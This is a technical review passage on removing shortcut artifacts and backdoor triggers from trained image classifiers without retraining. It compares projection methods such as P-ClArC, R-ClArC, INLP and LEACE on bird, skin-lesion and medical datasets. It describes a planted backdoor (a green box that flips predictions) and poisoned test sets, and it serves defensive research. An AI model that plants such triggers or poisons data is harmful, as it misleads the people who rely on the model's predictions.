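Bareeva and colleagues also compared the artifact directions with the average feature direction of each class. In ISIC 2019, the directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers were not perpendicular to the class directions. The overlap was large in an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of birds, where ten background objects served as shortcuts for one class. Nine of the ten object directions had an absolute cosine above 0.6 with at least one class direction, and the highest was 0.90. Projecting out an artifact direction whose cosine with a class direction is 0.90 leaves 44% of the class direction's length.

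Removing several artifacts together can erase a distinction between classes that no single artifact direction represents. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with artificial three-dimensional data. Clean samples are centred on (0, 8, 0) in class 1 and (6, 1, 1) in class 2. Two artifacts occur in class 1, with samples centred on (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). The artifacts shift the clean class-1 centre by (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). These shifts differ by (0, 7, 0), so removing both directions erases the second coordinate, which separates the classes. With the clean class-1 average as the reference point, the joint projection moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). The researchers found that the projection moved many class-2 samples across the fixed decision boundary.

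A cosine shows that two directions overlap, but not how much a correction would damage. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the damage directly. They let m be the improvement of a fitted predictor over the best constant guess, and define the interference of feature i with feature j as

1 − m(j after erasing i) / m(j before).

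For example, if erasing rulers reduces m for the diagnosis from 0.4 to 0.3, the interference is 0.25. The predictor is refitted after the erasure, so the score measures lost information. A fixed head can perform worse than the score indicates, because it is not refitted to the remaining information.

### Why a probe for the artifact picks up the task

An influential theoretical result suggests that entanglement is hard to avoid when the direction comes from a classifier. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study probes, which are classifiers trained to detect an unwanted feature in the activations. They make assumptions that favour the probe:

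- The extractor is frozen, and separate activations carry the unwanted feature and the task.
- The activations for the unwanted feature are enough to detect it perfectly.
- The probe is linear, maximises the margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest samples), and has a boundary through the origin.

The proof adds one unfavourable assumption about the ideal probe, which uses only the unwanted feature. For the samples nearest this probe's boundary, the task activations are assumed to also predict whether the unwanted feature is present. Under this assumption, the trained probe provably gives the task activations some weight, although this does not make it more accurate.

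Four samples are enough to show the mechanism.

| Sample | Task activation | Artifact activation |
|---|---|---|
| With artifact | 1 | 1 |
| With artifact | −1 | 3 |
| Clean | −1 | −1 |
| Clean | 1 | −3 |

The artifact activation alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1, the distance from the boundary to the samples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In both samples, the task activation has the same sign as the artifact activation, so giving the task activation some weight moves them further from the boundary. The other two samples move closer, but they started further away. The margin is largest when the weights are proportional to (1, 1), which tilts the probe 45 degrees away from the artifact direction and puts all four samples √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary.

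Projecting out this direction can make a good classifier worse. Suppose the head has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the artifact. After the projection, its weights are (0.5, −0.5), and the artifact counts as evidence against the class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using their gender, but starts using it after a projection meant to remove gender.

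The pattern direction avoids this error. In the example, the artifact samples average (0, 2) and the clean ones average (0, −2), so the difference between the averages lies exactly along the artifact activation. The proof therefore applies to SVM directions but not to the pattern direction. However, the pattern direction still tilts away from the artifact activation when the two groups have very different mixes of classes.

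Kumar and colleagues tested their predictions on text classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples with only one value of the unwanted feature, so that it could not learn to rely on that feature, and then froze the classifier. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats. In one task, the classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted feature was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

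Stopping early did not solve the problem. The researchers used a synthetic task in which the labels for the task and the unwanted feature agreed in 80% of the examples. They changed the unwanted feature in the text and measured how far the predicted probability moved. By the time accuracy began to fall, the predicted probability moved by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

P-ClArC removes one direction per artifact, so the mixing of features that occurs in the first round also applies to it, but the collapse after many rounds does not.

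### Responses and later work

Much of the damage in such experiments comes from removing too many directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed information about 45 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT, which had a word-prediction accuracy of 94.1% before the removal. INLP had to remove 765 directions and reduced accuracy to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions reduced it further, to 4.9%. Mean projection, which uses differences between averages as the pattern direction does, had to remove 45 directions and left accuracy at 65.4%. Removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%, so the loss from mean projection was due to the specific directions it removed. Some of that loss is expected, since grammar helps predict words.

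A more direct response is to estimate the artifact and task directions together. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) does this by requiring the two sets of directions to be perpendicular and removing a direction only if it predicts the artifact better than the task. In the paper's version of the frozen-classifier test, this was the only method that caused no loss. On Waterbirds, with bird and background matching in 90% of the training data, worst-group accuracy was 87.8%, against 72.4% without any removal and 71.8% with INLP. These figures come from a newly trained last layer, so they don't show how well a fixed head would do. The method also depends on the network representing the task and the artifact in sufficiently separate directions.

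*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* tests a similar idea on P-ClArC itself, with the weights fixed. It uses a VGG16 trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with a timestamp added to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. White boxes were also added, more often to images with a timestamp. With the ordinary pattern direction, P-ClArC helped slightly on images with timestamps but considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. The paper then adjusts the directions for the timestamp, the box and the 40 labelled facial attributes to make them nearly perpendicular to each other. With the adjusted timestamp direction, the corrected network performed well on both kinds of image.

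The boxes cannot fully explain the damage, because the clean test images contained none. The timestamp was 80 times as common in blond images, so the original direction probably included part of the difference between blond and other hair. Making that direction perpendicular to the "blond hair" direction would remove this part. But if the network represents the artifact partly along a valid feature, a perpendicular direction leaves that part of the artifact in place.

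Pont and Garth also separated features before erasing them, by learning a transformation of the activations that reduces interference between features. Applying it before existing erasure methods raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 percentage points, and the unwanted feature remained about as detectable as when those methods were used alone. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) instead restricts each edit to the region that activations of natural inputs occupy, on the hypothesis that this better preserves other features.

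The choice between projections that erase the same directions matters more when the head is fixed. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that two such projections give identical predictions if a linear head is retrained without regularisation, even if they move the samples to different places. With a fixed head, the predictions generally differ.

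Their experiments with language models show how projection affects a feature that is valid only for some words. Gender is a stereotype for "plumber" but part of the meaning of "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and a one-unit increase in its factual gender score multiplied them by 15.71. An ordinary projection along the covariance with the stereotype score, which is the pattern direction for that score, reduced these factors to 0.80 and 5.90, removing the stereotype's effect along with much of the valid information. A projection designed to preserve the covariance with the factual score reduced the stereotype factor to 0.79 but raised the factual one to 24.27, so it preserved the valid feature but exaggerated its effect.

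## Correcting only some samples: class-conditional and artifact-conditional variants

P-ClArC damages clean samples because it projects every sample, including those with nothing to correct. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), which projects a sample only if it meets a condition. R-ClArC uses the same weights and artifact directions as P-ClArC.

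### The algorithm

For each input x, R-ClArC works in four steps:

1. Run the network as usual, and keep the activations a(x) and the predicted class.
2. Calculate r(x), the set of artifacts to remove from this sample. If the set is empty, return the original prediction.
3. Otherwise, apply the joint projection formula to a(x), using only the directions and the reference point for the artifacts in r(x).
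4. Run only the head on the corrected activations, and return its prediction.

For an image with a band-aid but no reflection, artifact-conditional correction removes only the band-aid direction from the activations, whereas P-ClArC removes the directions of all known artifacts for every image.

Bareeva and colleagues tested three rules for r(x). The class condition selects an artifact if the predicted class is on a list of classes associated with that artifact. The artifact condition selects an artifact if a detector for that artifact detects it. The combined condition selects an artifact only if both of these conditions are met.

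Their detectors are linear SVMs applied to the activations at the layer where the projection acts. Each artifact thus has an SVM direction for detecting it and a separate pattern direction for removing it.

The extra computation is small because the extractor runs once, and the head runs a second time only for samples that meet the condition. With an artifact condition, the detector can identify these samples before the head runs. Storage needs more care, because each combination of artifacts has its own reference point, and ten artifacts have 1,023 possible combinations. An operator also can no longer fold the correction into a single set of weights. Even with a linear head and one artifact, the system must keep both the original and corrected heads and switch between them.

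R-ClArC checks the condition only once, on the original prediction. Suppose a skin image contains a reflection and a band-aid, and the network predicts the class associated with reflections. Under the class condition, R-ClArC removes the reflection's influence. The prediction may then change to the class associated with band-aids, but the band-aid's influence remains because the condition is not checked again.

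Conditioning also adds a new source of error, because the trigger can miss a sample that has the artifact, leaving it uncorrected, or fire on a clean sample, whose activations are then projected needlessly.

### What each condition can change

With one artifact and one associated class, the class condition applies the projection only to images that the network assigns to the associated class. If an image belongs to another class, that prediction is already wrong, so the projection can correct it but cannot introduce an error. If the image does belong to the associated class, the projection can only preserve the correct prediction or make it wrong. Images from the associated class that the network assigns to another class remain misclassified because the condition excludes them from the projection.

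This limit matters because projection often damages accuracy on the associated class. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), overall accuracy after P-ClArC was 88.3% in one setting and 66.8% in another, but accuracy on clean images from the class that contained the artifact was only 16.9% and 8.3%. Adding a class condition to the same projection could not have raised either figure for that class.

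The earlier example with a tilted direction shows how the variants differ. In that example, the artifact accompanied class A, so the class-conditional variant projects every sample the network assigns to A. The table assumes a detector that makes no mistakes.

| Sample | No correction | Every sample | Class condition | Artifact condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
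| Class B, clean | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Class A with artifact | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Class B with artifact | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

The class condition cannot protect the clean class-A sample, because the classifier predicts the same class for it as for a class-B sample with the artifact. The artifact condition protects it, but the class-A sample with the artifact is still misclassified, because the correction uses a bad direction even when the artifact is detected correctly.

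The class condition is more useful when a feature is an artifact for one class and valid for another. A stripe detector fires on both hurdles and zebras, so an artifact condition would remove the stripes from zebra pictures. A class condition that applies the correction only when the network predicts "horse" leaves every zebra it recognises unchanged. Requiring both conditions also leaves horses without hurdles unchanged.

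Bareeva and colleagues list three finer conditions that they did not test:

- Artifact relevance, which triggers the correction only if an attribution method finds that the artifact contributed to the prediction.
- Prediction strategy, which assigns each sample to a cluster of samples that the network classifies in a similar way, and triggers if someone has marked that cluster as undesirable.
- An expert's decision, made after looking at heatmaps and similar information.

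Artifact relevance could separate hurdles from zebras without a list of classes. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe a suitable score that applies the detector to the relevance of each activation for a given class instead of to the activation itself. Computing this score requires a backward pass through part of the network for each image. Having an expert decide takes far more time and is practical only for small numbers of images.

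### Birds with a backdoor

The first experiment used the backdoor in synthetic bird images (FunnyBirds), where a green box on class-0 birds made the network predict class 1. Bareeva and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 on these images. The class-conditional variant corrected only samples that the network predicted as class 1. Each table cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact, in percent.

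| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Every sample | 40.1 / 100 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 |
| Class condition | 40.1 / 100 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Artifact condition | 97.6 / 97.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |
| Both | 97.6 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

The appendix by Bareeva and colleagues gives 100 test birds per class but not how many have a box. The number appears to be 33, because the artifact accuracies are all multiples of 1/33 and the clean accuracies fit the remaining 167 images, 67 from class 0 and 100 from class 1. Each image with a box therefore changes the artifact accuracy by about three percentage points.

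These counts explain the ResNet18 results. The clean accuracy of 40.1% is 67/167, which is what a network scores if it assigns every image to class 0. Such a network would also have an F1 score of 28.6%, exactly the reported value. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) and recall (the share of that class's images that the network finds), here averaged over the classes. The 100% accuracy on images with the box doesn't show that the network classifies well, because all of those images show class-0 birds.

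The class condition gives the same result because the network assigns almost all clean class-1 birds to class 1. These all meet the condition, so the projection moves them to class 0. The network had already assigned the other birds to class 0. For a backdoor, the predicted class cannot distinguish images with the trigger from ordinary images of the target class.

The artifact condition does much better, with 163 of 167 clean images and 32 of 33 box images classified correctly. The condition must have missed the box in the one misclassified box image, because the projection would have moved that image to class 0. But the test contains no class-1 birds with a box, and the projection would probably assign those to class 0 too, since it assigned every clean image to class 0. The corrected network may just have replaced the rule "box means class 1" with "box means class 0".

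On VGG16 the projection has the opposite effect. The projected network's clean accuracy is 59.9% (100/167), so it always predicts class 1. The class condition projects only images that are already in class 1, and they stay in class 1. The correction therefore leaves the backdoor in place, and the accuracies are 98.8% and 27.3% both before and after it.

With the class condition, artifact relevance in VGG16 (the share of the heatmap on the box) fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, although no prediction appears to have changed. Lower artifact relevance therefore does not prove that the artifact has less influence on decisions.

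With a single artifact, a condition only determines whether the original answer or the projected one is used. In VGG16, the projected answer was wrong for all 33 images with the box, so even a perfect condition could not have raised artifact accuracy above 27.3%. In EfficientNet-B0, the limit is 9.1%, the sum of the accuracies with and without the projection. The box direction had an average cosine with the true shifts of 0.859 in EfficientNet-B0 and 0.824 in ResNet18, so better alignment does not guarantee that the projection works.

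### Birds with ten shortcuts

The second experiment used the ten background objects that served as shortcuts for class 0. To encourage the networks to use these objects, the researchers made classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak. They also gave every image at least ten background objects so the number of objects was not a cue. The class condition triggered on class 0 and removed all ten directions together.

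| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 86.6 / 97.0 |
| Every sample | 3.6 / 100 | 4.6 / 100 | 10.7 / 0.0 |
| Class condition | 93.3 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 |
| Artifact condition | 92.6 / 100 | 87.6 / 100 | 82.9 / 1.5 |
| Both | 93.3 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 66 images with the objects, all from class 0, and 934 without them, 34 of which are from class 0. In ResNet18, projecting every sample gave a clean accuracy of 3.6%, or 34/934, so the network assigned every image to class 0, the class the model already associated with the objects. The class-conditional variant projects only images already assigned to class 0, and they stay in class 0, so the predictions are again the same as the original model's. The identical scores for VGG16 suggest the same happens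 there.

EfficientNet-B0 fails differently. Its clean accuracy of 10.7% (100/934) and its F1 score are both consistent with a network that assigns every image to one class other than 0. With the class condition, every image that the network first assigns to class 0 therefore moves to that other class, and the corrected network never predicts class 0. Accuracy on images with the objects falls from 97.0% to zero, while clean accuracy falls by only 3.2 points because few clean images belong to class 0.

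Clean accuracy under the combined condition is also 83.4%, or 30 fewer correct answers than before. Only class-0 birds that a detector flags can become misclassified under this condition, so the detectors must have flagged at least 30 of the 34 clean class-0 birds. The condition should have protected these birds, since they contain none of the ten objects.

The held-out accuracies of 91.8% to 94.4% that the appendix reports for these ten detectors do not rule out such a failure, because the detectors may have learned to recognize class 0 instead of the objects. The objects occurred only in class 0, while the clean training samples came from the whole dataset. A detector that flagged every class-0 bird and nothing else would be right on all the artifact samples and wrong only on the few clean samples from class 0. With five clean samples for every artifact sample, it would score roughly 94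 to 96%. Taking the clean samples from the same class as the artifact samples would expose this shortcut, just as it improves the artifact direction.

### Skin images with real and pasted artifacts

The third experiment used ISIC 2019 and three of its real artifacts. The class condition associated band-aids and skin markers with melanocytic nevi (moles), and skin markers and reflections with benign keratosis (a harmless skin growth). The table gives clean and artifact accuracy on the original test images.

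| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 80.4 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 85.3 / 83.9 |
| Every sample | 61.0 / 80.4 | 63.8 / 76.8 | 51.5 / 60.7 |
| Class condition | 83.3 / 80.4 | 78.2 / 78.6 | 78.6 / 58.9 |
| Artifact condition | 83.0 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 82.1 | 83.5 / 60.7 |
| Both | 83.0 / 80.4 | 79.2 / 83.9 | 84.4 / 58.9 |

Projecting every sample lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points, and most of the conditions recovered nearly all of that loss. The artifact accuracies are multiples of 1/56, so one image changes them by 1.8 points, and most differences for ResNet18 and VGG16 amount to no more than a few images. EfficientNet-B0 clearly lost artifact accuracy, classifying 47 of the 56 artifact images correctly before correction and only 33 or 34 after each correction.

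The class condition also reduced the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 by 6.7 points. Its F1 score fell from 82.0% to 71.6%, roughly the drop expected if the network stopped recognising one of the eight classes. Benign keratosis is a likely candidate. Projecting every sample gave an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 score of 8.5%, which is consistent with a network that classifies every lesion as a mole. If the projection also changed keratosis predictions to mole, the network would never predict keratosis under the class condition.

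These artifact images mostly belong to the classes that the artifacts favour. To avoid this problem, the researchers made a second version of the test set, which they call the poisoned set, by pasting a reflection into every image. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy, then F1.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 / 50.2 | 20.1 / 17.7 | 57.9 / 57.1 |
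| Every sample | 45.1 / 14.4 | 56.8 / 24.3 | 51.7 / 8.5 |
| Class condition | 59.5 / 52.4 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 65.7 / 53.0 |
| Artifact condition | 46.2 / 43.8 | 27.6 / 15.4 | 59.8 / 45.1 |
| Both | 50.3 / 50.2 | 27.4 / 20.8 | 63.0 / 56.3 |

Projecting every sample gave VGG16 its highest accuracy, 56.8%, compared with 47.7% under the class condition. This is plausible because every image contains a reflection, so a condition can only leave some images uncorrected that should be corrected. But the class condition gave the higher F1 score. About half of the images in ISIC 2019 show moles, so a correction that pushes many predictions toward moles can raise accuracy while making the network worse at recognising rarer lesions.

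In Bareeva and colleagues' results on this test, the class condition did best overall, raising accuracy in all three networks and F1 in two. The artifact condition lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2%, an exception to their statement that R-ClArC consistently outperformed the original networks. For EfficientNet-B0, all three conditions raised accuracy but lowered F1.

The artifact condition should have triggered on every poisoned image, but in VGG16 it raised accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 36.7 points for projecting every sample. If a triggered image benefits equally under both methods, the condition acted on about a fifth of the images. This estimate is rough because the artifact condition also removes fewer directions. The network's reflection detector had a held-out accuracy of 93.4%, but it was trained on real reflections and may not have recognised many of the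 pasted ones.

### Stronger results on inserted medical artifacts

Pahde and colleagues tested conditional projection again in 2025 on networks with stronger artifacts. They inserted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They also added timestamps to 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, and brightened 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart in CheXpert. For testing, they inserted the artifact into images of all classes, so a network could not score well by always choosing one class for images with the artifact. Their description suggests that they conditioned the projection on the artifact. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy with the artifact inserted.

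| Network and data | None | Every sample | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC 2019 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16, HyperKvasir | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16, CheXpert | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, ISIC 2019 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50, HyperKvasir | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| Vision Transformer, ISIC 2019 | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
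| Vision Transformer, HyperKvasir | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Vision Transformer, CheXpert | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

In the two convolutional networks, conditional projection kept the whole benefit and avoided almost all of the damage. This is the best evidence for conditional projection, because the accuracies on artifact images cannot come from favouring a single class. In VGG16 on ISIC 2019, projecting every sample gave worse results on clean images than on images with the circle, so the circle must also have shifted activations outside the artifact direction.

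The transformers' results hardly changed. The projection did not harm clean images, but it failed to remove the artifact's influence, so applying it to only some samples could not improve the results.

Conditioning was also unnecessary for electrocardiograms. The researchers had added noise to the first second of one channel in half of the training recordings from patients with an enlarged left ventricle. When they added the noise to every test recording, the network wrongly diagnosed an enlarged left ventricle in 43% of the recordings from patients without one. Either projection reduced this share to 2% and left accuracy on clean recordings at 96%.

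Independent evidence is scarce because the two papers share several researchers. Delzer and Bender call R-ClArC the most recent method in its family but left it out of their comparison because it had appeared too recently.

### How wrong triggers affect accuracy

A simple mixture gives a first estimate of the damage from false alarms. Suppose that a detector flags a share p of clean samples at random. If clean accuracy is A₀ without the projection and A₁ with it, conditional correction gives

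(1 − p)A₀ + pA₁.

For ResNet18 with the backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 2% gives 0.98 × 98.8 + 0.02 × 40.1 = 97.6%, which matches the reported value. The appendix reports only a held-out accuracy of 94.1% for this detector, without separate rates for misses and false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5.9% would give an estimate of 95.3%.

Detectors tend to flag clean images that resemble the artifact, such as those where pale skin looks like a reflection, so false alarms are not really random. The flagged images probably lie far from the reference point along the artifact direction, where the projection changes the activations most. The mixture may therefore underestimate the damage.

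False alarms matter more when the artifact is rarer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images contain an artifact and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind of image correctly. It flags 19 of the artifact images and 49 of the 980 clean ones, so most of the corrected images are clean. If the projection lowers clean accuracy by 22.3 points, as it did for ResNet18 on the skin images, the false alarms produce about 11 new errors. The correction then has to fix at least 11 of the 19 flagged artifact images to keep overall accuracy level. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it has to fix only two or three, provided that the stricter threshold does not miss many more artifact images.

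Measures that ignore this imbalance can make a detector look better than it is. In Pahde and colleagues' VGG16, the timestamp detector at the last convolutional layer had an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. Average precision is the share of flagged images that contain the artifact, averaged over thresholds. At the fourth convolutional layer, the AUC was 0.97 and the average precision was 0.85. The detector may therefore work best at a different layer from the projection.

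Detectors can also miss many artifacts. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a filter that uses automatically discovered visual concepts to detect coloured patches in ISIC images. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained an artifact, but it found only 83.4% of the artifact images. The researchers used the filter to clean training data. If it had been used to trigger correction, it would have left about one in six artifact images uncorrected.

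An operator can limit false alarms by setting the detector's threshold. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) does this for language models, where a detector triggers an intervention against content that the model should no longer produce. The method sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of acceptable examples triggers the intervention. For a classifier, the operator would use clean images as the examples. In the ResNet18 backdoor experiment, the projection lowers clean accuracy by 58.7 points, so capping false alarms at 1.7% of clean images would keep the expected loss within one point.

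Other conditional methods for language models differ in how much a single trigger controls. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) checks its condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and then applies or omits the change for the whole answer, so a wrong trigger affects every word. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) adds a separate decision for each neuron. It estimates how the neuron's activation is distributed with and without the undesired concept, and changes the neuron only if its current value is more likely with the concept. A similar rule could limit the damage from a false alarm in an image classifier, but the result would no longer be an exact projection.

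### Choosing a condition

The class condition is the easiest to set up because it needs only a list of classes. It suits an artifact that is valid evidence for other classes, but it is a poor choice for a backdoor. It can work when a detector is unreliable, as on the poisoned skin images. Before using it, an operator should project the activations of clean images from the associated class and count how many the network still recognises.

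The artifact condition suits conspicuous artifacts that look much the same in every image, such as a timestamp or a backdoor trigger whose appearance is known. Its detector should be trained on artifacts like those expected in use, and on clean samples from the same classes. The combined condition is preferable when false alarms do more harm than misses, or when the artifact is a valid feature for other classes. In the VGG16 backdoor experiment, it avoided the false alarms that lowered clean accuracy to 95.2%, but left the backdoor in place.

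Projecting every sample is reasonable when nearly every input contains the artifact, or when tests show that clean accuracy hardly changes. If the classifier misclassifies artifact samples after projection, no rule for choosing which samples to project can help. The direction needs improving first, for example by separating it from valid features as in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. An operator can check for this problem before building a detector by projecting artifact samples from several classes and measuring accuracy on each class separately.

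## Other ways to erase a feature with the weights fixed

Projecting only the samples that meet a condition leaves the projection itself unchanged. A single projection can leave the artifact readable along other directions, or it can remove more than necessary. Research on concept erasure, much of it on language models, offers remedies for both problems. Other methods suppress individual learned features instead of a direction.

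### Repeating the projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses the first fault. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the unwanted feature in the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of all activations.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

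With one binary feature, each round removes one dimension. The classifier directions are perpendicular to each other, so the rounds combine into a single projection.

The brightness example shows how repeated rounds can remove more than the artifact. A clean image had the activations (b, b) and the same image with a patch had (b + 2, b), where b was −3, −1, 1 or 3. The classifier direction was proportional to (1, −1). Projecting it out leaves the clean samples at (b, b) and moves the patched ones to (b + 1, b + 1). The patched samples still have a higher average, and a suitable threshold along (1, 1) classifies five of the eight samples correctly. A second round that removes this direction too sends every sample to (0, 0), which erases the brightness information. A single projection along the pattern direction, (1, 0), would have removed the patch and kept the brightness in the second activation.

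INLP also uses more projections than it needs on real data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors with one projection along the difference of averages. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

INLP was also designed to include some retraining. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the projection may harm the last layer's performance, so they retrain that layer on the projected activations. If the last layer stays fixed, any harm from the projection remains.

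### Removing as little as possible

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) addresses both faults without iterating. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that samples with and without a feature have the same average activations if and only if no linear classifier can detect the feature better than a constant predictor.

One direction of the proof assumes that both groups have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's average activations, so both groups have the same average score. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average score. A constant predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well as the linear classifier.

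The guarantee applies to the loss but not to the accuracy. For example, suppose that after erasure the clean samples have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the artifact samples have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six samples correctly.

The pattern projection already makes the averages equal, because it removes the difference between them. LEACE achieves the same with a smaller change. Let μ be the average of all samples, Σ the covariance matrix of their activations and p the pattern, the difference between the group averages. If Σ has an inverse, the correction is

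r(a) = a − W⁻¹PW(a − μ), with W = Σ^(−1/2).

The matrix W whitens the activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P keeps only the component along the whitened pattern Wp, and W⁻¹ reverses the whitening. For one artifact this simplifies to

r(a) = a − p qᵀ(a − μ), with q = Σ⁻¹p / (pᵀΣ⁻¹p).

The plain projection has the same form with q = p / (pᵀp). Both methods move a sample along the pattern, and q determines how far. In LEACE, q points along the direction that a least-squares classifier would use to detect the artifact. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

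LEACE's choice of q also gives the smallest mean squared change. Any linear correction subtracts M(a − μ) for some matrix M, and the group averages become equal only if Mp = p. The mean squared change is the sum of mᵢᵀΣmᵢ over the rows mᵢ of M. Row by row, the condition Mp = p is mᵢᵀp = pᵢ. Minimising each term subject to this condition gives mᵢ = pᵢq, so M = pqᵀ.

#### The brightness example again

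In the brightness example, the pattern is (2, 0), the overall average is (1, 0), and the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [6, 5; 5, 5] and Σ⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 1.2],

with semicolons separating the rows. Then Σ⁻¹p = (2, −2) and pᵀΣ⁻¹p = 4, so q = (0.5, −0.5). LEACE subtracts a₁ − 1 − a₂ from the first activation and leaves the second alone. The result is (a₂ + 1, a₂).

| Sample | Activations | Plain projection, clean reference | LEACE | LEACE, clean reference |
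|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, clean | (−3, −3) | (0, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) |
| Dark, with patch | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) |
| Bright, clean | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Bright, with patch | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Mean squared change, all eight samples | | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The plain projection removes all information about brightness from the first activation, so a head that reads brightness there would fail. LEACE uses the second activation to calculate how much of the first is due to brightness, and keeps that part.

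The last column replaces μ with the clean average z, as P-ClArC does. The overall change is larger than with μ, but the clean samples stay where they were and each patched sample moves to its clean version. The guarantee still holds because shifting all samples equally cannot separate the groups. The clean reference is therefore the more natural choice for a fixed head. The recovery is perfect only because only brightness and the patch vary in this example.

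The main practical difficulty with LEACE is estimating Σ. A few hundred samples are too few to estimate it reliably for 512 pooled activations, let alone for thousands of flattened ones.

#### Evidence from fixed networks

Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input of every block in seven language models without retraining them. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the same covariance directions without whitening. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE raised the loss less than SAL in all seven models. Some of the difference may come from the reference point, which this version of SAL lacked.

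A second experiment removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. With the classifier unchanged, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier after the erasure raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

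### Why a nonlinear head can still read the artifact

Groups with equal averages can still have different distributions. Suppose that after erasure, the value a is −1 or 1 for clean samples and −3 or 3 for artifact samples. Both groups average zero, so no linear classifier can improve on a constant prediction. But two ReLU units can compute ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), which is 1 for every clean sample and 3 for every artifact sample.

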